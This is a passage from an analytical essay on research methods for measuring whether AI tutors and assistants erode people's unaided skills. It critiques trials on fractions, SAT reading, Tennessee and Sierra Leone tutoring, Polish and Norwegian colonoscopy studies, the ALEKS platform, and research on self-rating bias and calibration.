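The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone solved three pre-test problems before learning which group they were in, and the researchers excluded people based only on those scores, so the AI could not have affected who stayed in. In this experiment, the comparison group also lost a sidebar of worked solutions before the test. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the comparison group 77% (d = −0.19, or −0.20 in the October version), an effect less than half the size of the first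 experiment's. Because the researchers changed the exclusions and the sidebar together, nobody can say how much each change contributed to the smaller effect.

The October version adds a stricter check, limited to people who had solved all three pre-test problems. Among them, the AI group solved 78% and the comparison group 85% (p = 0.03). The counts in this check are slightly inconsistent, since removing 173 of the 318 people in the comparison group should leave 145, but the paper reports 140. This discrepancy is unlikely to change the result much.

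The check is also relevant to the claim about giving up. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and in this subset the AI group skipped 7% of problems while the comparison group skipped 5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Extra skipping can therefore explain at most 2 points of the 7-point gap, and the rest came from wrong answers.

One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was also among the practice problems in both fraction experiments. People who had worked it out themselves a few minutes earlier may have remembered the answer better than people who had copied it, so some of the gap may reflect memory of that answer rather than skill with fractions.

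A third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US university entrance test. After five questions with or without AI, the AI group averaged 76% correct on three further questions and the comparison group 89% (d = −0.42). With 168 people in the analysis, the true effect could be anywhere from −0.11 to −0.73. The researchers again excluded people based on a pre-test question and an attention check, which removed 19 of 104 people from the AI group and 14 of 97 from the comparison group. In October they also reported that the gap remains if they drop the two lowest scorers in the AI group, which leaves 83 people in each group. This shows that those two people weren't responsible for the gap, but equal group sizes don't make the groups comparable.

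Together, the later experiments are decent evidence that people do somewhat worse immediately after losing an AI that gave them answers. Pay didn't depend on correct answers in any of the three, so part of the decline may be because people tried less hard. Nobody tested the participants again an hour or a day later.

The general rule is not to drop people from the analysis because of anything the tool could have changed. This mattered in Oreopoulos and Low's Tennessee study, where students left the remedial classes once their mathematics improved. If the AI tutor worked, the students it helped most would leave, and an analysis of those who remained would compare the students it had helped least with an ordinary comparison group. The researchers therefore kept every student who had entered the classes, including those who later left. When they restricted the sample to students still in the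 classes, the AI group's starting scores fell significantly below the comparison group's.

### Having each person work both ways

In a crossover design, each person works with the tool for one period and without it for another, in random order. This suits output scores very well because it removes differences between people from the comparison. To detect an effect of d = 0.2 with 80% power when a person's two scores correlate at 0.7, a crossover needs about 118 people in total, while comparing the final scores of two separate groups needs 784. A firm that wants to know whether an assistant speeds up its translators can have each of them translate some documents with it and others without.

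The design usually fails for measuring unaided capability, because people keep what they learned with the tool after it is removed. Suppose everyone scores 50 at the start, a month with an AI tutor adds 10 points, and a month of ordinary study adds 4.

| Order | After first month | After second month |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor, then ordinary study | 60 | 64 |
| Ordinary study, then tutor | 54 | 64 |

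Scores after a tutor month average (60 + 64) ÷ 2 = 62, and scores after an ordinary month average (54 + 64) ÷ 2 = 59. The tutor appears to add 3 points more than ordinary study, when it actually adds 6. Comparing each month's gain would give the right answer in this example, but only because the gains add up. In practice, people may have less left to learn in the second month, or may carry over a habit of asking for answers. By the end everyone has used the tutor, so later tests cannot measure its lasting effect.

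The design can still work if each period teaches something different. Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller tested an AI tutor with 194 students in a Harvard physics course (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Students took one lesson with the tutor and another in an active-learning class, where they worked in groups with an instructor. The order was randomised. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the tutor roughly doubled students' gains on a test immediately after the lesson. Knowing the physics in one lesson probably didn't help much with the other, so carry-over is a small worry. But we can't tell from this study whether using the tutor made anyone better at learning physics in general, because every student used it.

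### What the comparison group should get

An effect is always relative to something, and changing the comparison changes the question:

| Comparison group gets | Question the trial answers |
|---|---|
| No practice at all | Do people learn anything by practising with the AI? |
| Whatever they would normally use | Would adding the AI improve on current practice? |
| A search engine | Is the AI better than looking things up? |
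| A human tutor | Can the AI do as well as a person? |
| The same AI, limited to hints | Does it matter whether the AI gives answers? |

Comparing AI with no practice makes AI look better than it is, since almost any practice beats none. Comparing it with normal practice is most useful to someone deciding whether to buy it, but normal practice varies from place to place and now often includes AI. A search engine is a demanding and realistic alternative, though researchers have to block the AI-written answers that many search engines now put above their results.

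A human tutor is an expensive comparison, and without a third group that gets no tutoring, a tie could mean that both tutors taught a lot or that neither taught anything. *StudentBench* included such a group. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi with 165 students at five UK secondary schools. The trial compared human tutors with an AI whose every message a human tutor checked before sending. After help from the AI, students solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, versus 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. The platform presented the tutor as human in both cases, so students' beliefs about AI can't explain the gap. However, the trial tested an AI under constant expert supervision, which costs more than an AI alone.

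Comparing restricted and unrestricted use of the same AI isolates the effect of the restriction. In the Turkish school trial, the version that gave hints avoided the harm caused by the unrestricted version. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, got a different result with 334 university students preparing for an exam that paid for good performance. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor at any time, and some could use it only after reading first. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those who had to read first. However, the restriction in this trial was a delay in access to the tutor, whereas the Turkish tutor withheld answers.

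### Three tutor trials from 2026

Three large trials published in 2026 seem to contradict one another about whether AI tutors help. The trials also differed in what their comparison groups received and which outcomes they measured.

| Trial | AI group | Comparison group | Measure | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Gemini in half of mathematics lessons for eight weeks | Standard lessons | Mathematics test by an outside firm | +0.26 |
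| Tennessee | Khan Academy with an AI tutor in remedial classes | Usual remedial classes, often with other software | District's regular mathematics test | +0.06 a school year |
| US university | AI tutor built into courses | Same courses without it | Final grades | −0.37 |

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, covers 1,763 students in 48 classrooms at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that mostly asks questions instead of giving answers. Google was testing its own product, so it hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests and score them without knowing who had used Gemini. The true effect could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49.

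All the teachers attended the same day of training before the draw, so training alone can't explain the gain. But the Gemini classes also got tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed a four-part lesson plan. The trial shows that the whole package beat standard lessons. Measuring how much Gemini contributed would require another group with the same devices, pairs and lesson plan, but with ordinary educational software instead of Gemini.

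Of the 1,547 students who took the first test, 124 (8%) missed the last one, and 214 others joined in between. The main analyses use the 1,423 who took both. Losing only 8% probably didn't create the result, unless the two groups lost very different students.

The report also gives an effect of 0.38 for the 69% of students who completed at least 12 hours with Gemini. This is roughly 0.258 ÷ 0.69, a calculation that assumes students who completed fewer than 12 hours gained nothing. That is unlikely for a student who completed 11. The report's estimate of 0.016 per hour implies only about 0.19 for 12 hours. The 0.26 estimate is safer because it comes from comparing the classrooms as they were randomly assigned.

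Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to practise on Khan Academy, a free learning site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The tutor gives hints and questions but no answers. The comparison year groups had their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other mathematics software without a conversational AI. This teaching is harder to beat than the lessons in Sierra Leone.

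The gain of 0.06 a school year combines both years and falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. It may also have little to do with AI. Students practised for about 30 minutes a week, but in the second year the median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found similar gains per hour. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the structured practice probably produced most of the gain. A group with Khan Academy but no Khanmigo would have tested this directly.

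In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors across several subjects at a US university. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. The October abstract of an earlier version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the 0.37 figure for grades. The newer version adds an estimate for all the courses together, a drop of 0.29 standard deviations that isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold.

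Final grades are a poor measure of what students can do unaided. They usually combine exams with coursework that students can do with AI, and some courses also give marks for taking part, so a fall in activity could lower grades without any loss of knowledge. Students in the comparison sections could presumably still use public chatbots. If so, the trial measured the effect of adding an official tutor to the AI that students already had, and it provides little evidence about the effect of having AI compared with having none.

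*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a larger trial, in which instructors built AI tools for their own classes and 7,200 students took part over three semesters. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations on exams designed so that students couldn't use AI, while activity in the courses didn't change. The researchers credit the instructors' knowledge of their own students. They may be right, but the exam design alone could explain part of the difference from Jing Liu's results. A trial could test their explanation by randomly assigning instructors either to use a standard tutor or to design their own, and giving all students the same supervised exam.

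## Comparisons that were not randomised

Most trials of AI tools randomly assign who gets the tool, but participants choose how to use it. A comparison of those who asked for explanations with those who asked for answers is therefore not randomised, and any difference in ability between the two groups may have existed before the trial.

In the trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Contractor and Reyes, people who used AI as a tutor did better later than people who had it do the work. But a gap like this can appear even if the AI has no effect. Suppose half the people in a trial are good at the subject and will score 80 on the unaided test whatever they do, and the other half will score 40. If three-quarters of the strong people ask for explanations and three-quarters of the weak ones ask for answers, those who asked for explanations will average 70 and those who asked for answers 50.

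### Assigned help and chosen use

Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the form of help, as the Turkish school trial did. The tool caused the difference between the trial's two chatbot groups, but that difference doesn't exactly measure the effect of thinking harder, because students given hints can ignore them and students given answers can ask for an explanation. A trial like this can help a school choose between tools, but a student deciding how to use a tool needs to know how the same person would have done after using it differently, which is harder to find out.

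*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, May 2026) contains both randomised and non-randomised comparisons. It used the same kind of logic puzzle as the experiment with cheap and costly AI, and people again worked unaided before and after a practice phase. This time every request deducted 0.2 points, and the amount of information it gave was assigned at random. Of the 132 people in the analysis, 42 had no AI, 47 could ask for the position of one object per puzzle, and 43 could ask for the positions of three.

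In the last phase, people who had been offered one position did somewhat worse than people who had no AI (p = 0.08). People who had been offered three positions did better than the no-AI group while they had the AI and about as well once it was gone.

The results look much more alarming when people are compared by how much help they chose to use. The researchers paired each of 24 heavy users, who had asked for help on more than 40% of the practice puzzles, with a non-user who had been about as fast and accurate in the first phase. In the last phase, heavy users placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while their partners placed 4.99 in 78 seconds, or about 2.2 correct placements per minute against 3.8. The 36 lighter users did about as well as their own partners.

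Pairing people by their first scores doesn't make them alike. In the group offered three positions, people who started out weaker asked for help on 37% of puzzles, and people who started out stronger asked on 22%. If heavy users tend to be weaker, a heavy user and a non-user with the same first score probably reached it differently, the heavy user by having a good eight minutes and the non-user by having a bad eight minutes. Suppose heavy users average 40 on such tests and non-users average 60, the correlation between tests is 0.7 within each group, and AI has no effect. Then two people who both scored 50 at first can expect different scores later:

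heavy user: 40 + 0.7 × (50 − 40) = 47

non-user: 60 + 0.7 × (50 − 60) = 53

The pairs match perfectly at the start but finish 6 points apart because of regression to the mean. Pairing also doesn't account for anything that happens during practice. For example, someone who loses interest halfway through may both ask for more help and do worse later.

Choosing when to ask for help also affects comparisons within one person's work. People who could ask for one position did worse on the puzzles where they asked than on those where they didn't. Wu and colleagues suspect that the weak help interrupted people's reasoning, but people also tend to ask for help when a puzzle is hard.

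The randomised comparison is fairer, but it could easily have missed real harm from heavy use. If heavy use did lower people's speed by about 1.7 placements per minute and lighter use did no harm, the average loss among the 90 people offered AI, 24 of whom were heavy users, would be about 0.45 (1.7 × 24 ÷ 90). In the experiment with cheap and costly AI, the margin of error for a comparison of this kind was about twice that.

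Splitting people by their first scores is sounder than splitting them by their use of the AI, because those scores came before anyone saw it. In the last phase, people who started stronger led those who started weaker by 2.56 placements per minute in the group offered three positions, and by 1.46 in the group without AI. The researchers conclude that informative AI widens the gap. But they tested each gap separately, not the difference between them. With only about 20 people in each half of a group, that difference of 1.1 placements per minute could easily be due to chance.

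### Changing how people use AI

Researchers can also choose at random whose behaviour they try to change. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment of this kind with 704 adults in the UK. (Sebastian Maier also led the pooled analysis of coding studies.) Everyone practised ten fraction problems, saw the correct solution after each, and then solved six new problems alone. Four of the five groups had an assistant that offered guidance and gave a full answer only if asked.

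After each practice problem, people in the feedback groups read a short AI-written note about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice about their own understanding. People in the reward groups earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. In the other groups, a correct answer always earned 10 points. The points had no cash value.

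| Group | People | Practice problems with a request for the full answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with rewards | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Across the four AI groups, people with feedback asked for the full answer on about 11.5% of problems, compared with 16.5% for people without it. Those with feedback scored about 65.5% on the test, compared with 60% for those without.

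Maier and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so someone who gets 60% of questions right has odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Feedback multiplied the odds of requesting a full answer by 0.47 and the odds of a correct test answer by 1.51. The increase in the odds of a correct answer would raise a person's score from 60% to 69%. The average score rose by less because the ratio describes the change for a given person, and the scores of people who get almost everything right or almost everything wrong can't change much.

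Both results are borderline. The true odds ratio could be anywhere from 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and from 0.98 to 2.33 for test answers. The researchers counted both as significant because they had announced in advance that they would use one-sided tests. The usual two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.06.

The rewards had no detectable effect on either outcome, although the odds ratio for requesting a full answer was 0.66 (range 0.31 to 1.40). But they made people less likely to consult the assistant at all, so they may have discouraged useful questions as well as requests for answers.

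AI alone didn't clearly harm anyone either. The gap between 62% and 65% could easily be due to chance, and feedback brought AI users back to roughly the level of people without AI. One possible reason for the lack of clear harm is that people had to ask explicitly for an answer. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did, whereas 61% of the AI users in Grace Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments said they used the assistant mainly to get answers.

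### Whether fewer requests caused the better scores

Because feedback was assigned at random, the experiment is evidence that feedback reduced requests for answers and raised test scores. It doesn't prove that scores rose because people made fewer requests.

A rough calculation suggests that this was not the only reason. If it were, a fall of 5 percentage points in requests would have produced a rise of 5.5 points in scores. At that rate, someone who asked for every answer would score 110 points lower than someone who asked for none, which is impossible on a test with a maximum of 100.

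People who asked for full answers more often also did worse on the test, with 32% lower odds of a correct answer for each additional 10 percentage points of requests. Even if the requests caused all of that difference, a 5-point fall in requests would give an odds ratio of only about 1.2, not 1.51. Chance could explain the mismatch, because the estimates are imprecise, but the notes could also have worked in other ways, such as by making people try harder or read the solutions more carefully. Most people with the plain assistant never asked for a full answer, so feedback could not have helped people like them by reducing requests.

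The link between requests and scores probably also reflects who made the requests. People who were more confident that they could do fractions without AI asked for fewer answers and scored higher, and so did people who enjoy thinking hard. Maier and colleagues adjusted for confidence, but they could not adjust for prior fraction skills because they had no pre-test.

Giving the same notes to people without AI would show whether the notes help by themselves. To measure the harm from requesting answers, researchers could switch off full answers on randomly chosen practice problems, so that people had to work those out themselves, and then test them on the same operations.

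### The colonoscopy study

Workplaces seldom run randomised trials, so much of the evidence about working professionals comes from comparing records from before and after a tool arrived. The best-known example is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for cancers and for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen.

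In the roughly three months before the AI software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The centres were taking part in a randomised trial in which the AI software switched on or off automatically depending on the date. Doctors didn't choose which patients to examine without AI, so they are unlikely to have saved it for difficult cases. But the randomisation covered only the period after the software arrived, so it allows a fair comparison between days with and without AI that winter, but not between that winter and the previous autumn.

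Patients may have differed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, who may have had fewer adenomas to find. The median age fell from 62 to 59, but age can't explain much of the drop in detection. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by 29 percentage points to lower detection by 6 points. The share of men rose, which should have increased detection. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so researchers couldn't fully adjust for it.

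An earlier trial found that this software raised detection by about a fifth, so if nothing else had changed, doctors using it should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients. They found them in 25.3%, a lower rate than before the software was introduced. Whatever reduced detection in examinations without AI seems to have reduced it in examinations with AI too. The patients could have had fewer adenomas, or doctors could have become less thorough in inspecting the bowel even when using AI, which can mark only what the camera shows.

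Doctors may also have been busier. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors tired or rushed. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to check this. The size of the rise is uncertain because the four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations to the first period, which are oddly similar numbers if these were all the eligible examinations.

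Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software. Patients would suffer either way, but a lapse in attention needs a different remedy from a lost skill.

Detection fell by 8 and 12 percentage points at the two centres where it started highest, and by about 1 and 4 points at the others. The researchers suggest that regression to the mean may explain the large falls. It could explain why detection fell more at those two centres, but it could explain the fall in the average only if the centres had joined the study because of unusually good results.

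The journal published several letters in response. In one, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who practise one task less may be redirecting their attention to others, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions, and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

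### Later evidence from colonoscopy

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no sign of it. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after they stopped. The odds ratio from before to after was 0.93 (range 0.76 to 1.12). If the two studies' measures of detection are comparable, this range excludes a loss as large as the one in Poland, where the odds ratio was 0.69.

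Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. But the Norwegian study had no comparison group either, and its seven less experienced doctors were still learning. They found polyps in 31.9% of patients before AI and 36.3% after it. The two sets of examinations were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary experience could have hidden some harm from AI.

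A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline. A letter about it, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Patients with more serious disease may instead have been more likely to have an examination without AI, although the letter describes the groups as well matched. In a study like this, it's important to know who or what decided when to use the AI.

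### Supervised and unsupervised tests

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), the platform study that Fan cites, analysed records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. The researchers couldn't see who used AI, so they compared two types of problem. Students could paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but a graph problem required them to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which was much harder to hand over to a chatbot.

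By late 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems had fallen by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. These falls could have occurred without most students changing their behaviour. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the times, so if copying a problem takes a tenth as long as solving it, copying about one problem in seven would produce the 27% fall.

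The researchers measured what students knew with a college placement test that students can retake after practising on the platform. Some took it under supervision and others alone. One question in 30 was an extra one chosen at random, so the platform's choice of questions for each student couldn't bias the results.

| Placement test | Time on word problems, relative to graph problems | Odds of solving word problems, relative to graph problems |
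|---|---|---|
| Supervised | No detectable change | Down 25% |
| Unsupervised | Down 12% | Up 85% |

This contrast helps to separate lost learning from outside help. The supervised scores suggest that students had become worse at word problems, and the shorter times suggest that many were getting help. A school that looked only at unsupervised scores would conclude that its students had improved. A general decline in mathematics, perhaps after the pandemic, should have affected graph problems too.

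Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can readily explain why the two results point in opposite directions. But the results could have different causes. If students' reading had become worse for reasons unrelated to AI, they would do worse on word problems under supervision, while their use of chatbots would hide the weakness on unsupervised tests. The results would then look the same even if practising with AI had done no harm. However, supervised scores on the two types of problem had moved roughly in parallel before ChatGPT's release, so the decline in reading would have had to begin at about the time of the release.

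AI could also have reduced learning even if students did not copy their practice problems. Students usually take the first placement test unsupervised. If they use a chatbot on it, the platform may credit them with skills they lack and assign less practice on word problems. A college could reduce that risk by supervising the first test.

The platform has millions of records but much less evidence on learning. The supervised result comes from 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The practice times and test scores come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether those who rushed their practice did worse later. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there.

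Some reports made the fall sound larger than it was. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a drop from about 80% of word problems correct to about 60% as a reduction of roughly 25% in the odds. But 80% correct means odds of 4 to 1, and a 25% reduction makes them 3 to 1, or 75% correct. A drop to 60% would cut the odds by more than 60%.

Platforms can also run randomised trials. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes one that randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students to practise mathematics with or without AI support on a platform called NUMI. A week later, the students took a test covering both practised and unpractised material. In a trial like this, researchers don't have to guess who used AI from how quickly students answered.

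### Staggered starts, outages and random encouragement

When some sites get an AI tool months before others, the later sites can show what would have happened without it. Suppose one clinic gets AI in January and another in July. Between autumn and spring, clinicians' detection rate when working without AI falls by 6 percentage points at the first clinic and by 3 at the second. If whatever caused the second clinic's fall affected the first equally, AI accounts for the other 3 points of the first clinic's fall.

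The four Polish centres started using AI within 19 days of one another. All of them had it by the time the screening programme was suspended, so there was no centre without AI in which to measure the effect of the suspension alone.

Staggered starts can mislead if the sites that go first differ from the rest, for example because they have keener managers or worse results. Sites that already have the tool also make poor comparisons for those just starting. If skills at the early sites are still declining, a late site can look good beside them even if its own skills are declining too. Researchers should compare each new site only with sites that don't have the tool yet. An employer can avoid systematic differences between early and late sites by drawing lots for the order.

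Outages take the tool away from everyone at once, including people who would never volunteer for an unaided test. When an AI assistant for customer-support agents went down, agents who had used it kept part of their earlier gain. To attribute that to learning from the AI, researchers need to know how agents without the assistant progressed over the same months. Comparing the hours before and during an outage measures only what people lose when the tool is unavailable. Outages also tend to be short and disruptive, and people may put off their hardest cases until the tool returns, which would make their unaided work look better than it is.

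Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling regular periods of work without AI and tracking performance with and without it separately. If a hospital chose the periods at random and didn't announce them in advance, staff couldn't save easy cases for those periods. Going without the AI would have to be safe for patients.

Researchers can also let everyone use a tool and randomly encourage some people to try it. They then compare everyone who received the encouragement with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used the tool. If the encouragement affects scores only by changing who uses the tool, and doesn't put anyone off, then

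effect on people persuaded to use it = difference in average scores ÷ difference in the share using it

Suppose 60% of staff who receive an invitation use an AI tool, compared with 30% of other staff, and the invited staff later average 58.5 on an unaided test while the others average 60. The estimated effect on people who used the tool because they were invited is −1.5 ÷ 0.3 = −5 points. This estimate doesn't apply to people who would have used the tool without an invitation, or to those who wouldn't use it even if invited. Dividing by 0.3 also more than triples the margin of error, so to be equally precise, a study like this needs about 11 times as many people as a trial in which everyone follows their assignment.

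The impossible figure of 110 points in Maier and colleagues' experiment came from the same kind of division, with requests for answers in place of use of the tool. It suggests that the feedback may have affected scores through something other than requests for answers. An invitation that only provides a login is less likely to have this problem than a training session, which might improve people's work even if they never open the tool.

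## Measuring confidence and the bias in self-ratings

An unaided test takes time to write, run and mark, so many studies of AI tools ask people how able they feel instead. Rating a statement such as "I can analyse data well" from 1 to 5 takes a few seconds. But people choose a rating by judging what they have recently seen themselves do against their idea of what counts as good, and either can change while their ability stays the same.

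A clear explanation can make readers feel they understand more than they do. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), which reviews research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. Longer explanations from an AI made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch suggests that readers also become more confident in their own understanding, because following a fluent explanation feels much like being able to give one. Koch also describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence the AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident when they no longer had its help.

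People may also take credit for what a tool did. Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported in 2015 that people who had just looked up explanations online rated themselves better able to explain unrelated topics than people who hadn't searched.

Sometimes a self-rating question changes meaning between surveys. Before people have an AI tool, "How well can you write a report?" means writing one alone. Three months later, it may mean writing one with the tool. Someone could answer 3 and then 5, and be right both times, without getting better at writing reports alone. Asking separately about work with and without AI avoids this.

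### When the standard moves

Suppose Erin rates her data analysis skills 4 out of 5. She then takes a course with an AI tutor and learns, among other things, how many ways an analysis can go wrong. Afterwards she rates herself 3.5. When asked to look back, she rates her skills before the course as a 2.

ordinary change = 3.5 − 4 = −0.5

retrospective change = 3.5 − 2 = +1.5

The course made her slightly worse by the first method and helped her a lot by the second. If the second is right, her first rating was too high because she didn't yet know what good analysis involves. In that case, her standard rose between the two ratings, which is called response shift, so the 4 and the 3.5 aren't comparable.

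The psychologist George Howard and his colleagues described the problem in 1979. They had evaluated a workshop meant to make people less dogmatic, and the participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards. Interviews suggested that the workshop had shown them how dogmatic they had been all along. The researchers recommended a retrospective pre-test, in which people rate their present and past selves in one sitting after the programme, so that they judge both by the same standard.

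Random assignment doesn't remove response shift, because the course or tool changes the standard people rate themselves against only in the group that gets it. If everyone on Erin's course answered as she did, and a comparison group rated itself 4 both times, subtracting the comparison group's change from the course group's would still give −0.5.

The retrospective method has its own bias. People who have spent weeks on a programme expect to have improved, and if they don't feel much more capable now, they can still see an improvement by remembering themselves as less capable than they were. In 1984 Michael Conway and Michael Ross tested this with a study-skills course that did not raise students' grades. Students who took the course remembered their original self-ratings as lower than they had been, while students on the waiting list showed no such bias. Conway and Ross asked students to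 recall their original ratings, not to rate their past ability again, so a change in the students' standards can't easily explain the error. A comparison group can't remove this bias, because only the people who took the course expect it to have worked.

To estimate how far the standard has moved, researchers can have people rate the same fictional person before and after the course. Erin might read about an analyst who makes clear charts but can't tell whether a difference is due to chance. If she gives the analyst a 4 before the course and a 2.5 after it, her standard has risen by about 1.5 points. Her original self-rating of 4 would be about 2.5 by her new standard, so her improvement is 3.5 − 2.5 = +1. The remaining half point of the retrospective change may come from her expecting to have improved. This method assumes her standard moved equally for herself and the analyst, and the result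 is still only her opinion of her ability.

When a question is more concrete, the standard people use to rate themselves is less likely to change. For example, researchers can ask people "How many of these ten problems could you solve without AI?" and then check their answers by having them try the problems without AI.

### Two kinds of calibration

Once people have both rated their confidence and taken a test, researchers can measure calibration, or how closely the two match. The simplest measure is

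overconfidence = average confidence − percentage of answers that are right

A person who is 80% confident on average and gets 65% right is overconfident by 15 points. A negative result means underconfidence.

The other common measure is whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means every right answer got a higher rating than every wrong one, and an AUC of 0.5 means the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

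Someone can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose Farah and Gil each answer ten questions and get six right:

| | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 60% each | 60% each | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gil | 95% each | 80% each | 89% | +29 points | 1 |

Farah knows how well she does overall but cannot tell which answers to check. Gil greatly overrates his work, but he would find every mistake by rechecking the answers he rated below 90%. Gil's overconfidence matters more to an employer deciding who can work unsupervised, while Farah's low AUC matters more to one who wants staff to catch their own errors.

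Group averages can hide poor calibration. If half the people in a group are overconfident by 20 points and the other half are underconfident by 20, average overconfidence is zero. It therefore helps to also report the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), which applies both measures to AI systems, warns that the AUC depends on how good someone is at the task. A higher AUC may therefore reflect more skill rather than better self-knowledge. The AUC also can't be calculated for someone who gets every answer right or every answer wrong, which is more likely on a short test. Maier and colleagues had to exclude 303 of their 704 participants for this reason after a six-question test.

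### The law-school test experiments

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence on AI and overconfidence. In its first experiment, 246 American adults answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. Each question had a GPT-4o chat window beside it, and people had to send at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

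The AI users averaged 12.98 correct answers but thought they had got 16.50 right. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who answered the same questions without AI averaged 9.45. The paper's summary gives the improvement as three points and the overestimate as four, but both are about 3.5.

The first experiment did not establish that AI makes people overconfident, though many readers concluded that it does. It had no group without AI, and people often overestimate themselves on hard tests. The second experiment included a group without AI and promised everyone a small bonus for an accurate estimate.

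| Group | People | Correct answers (of 20) | Own estimate | Overestimate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with AI | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 | 0.62 |
| Second experiment, with AI | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 | 0.62 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 | 0.61 |

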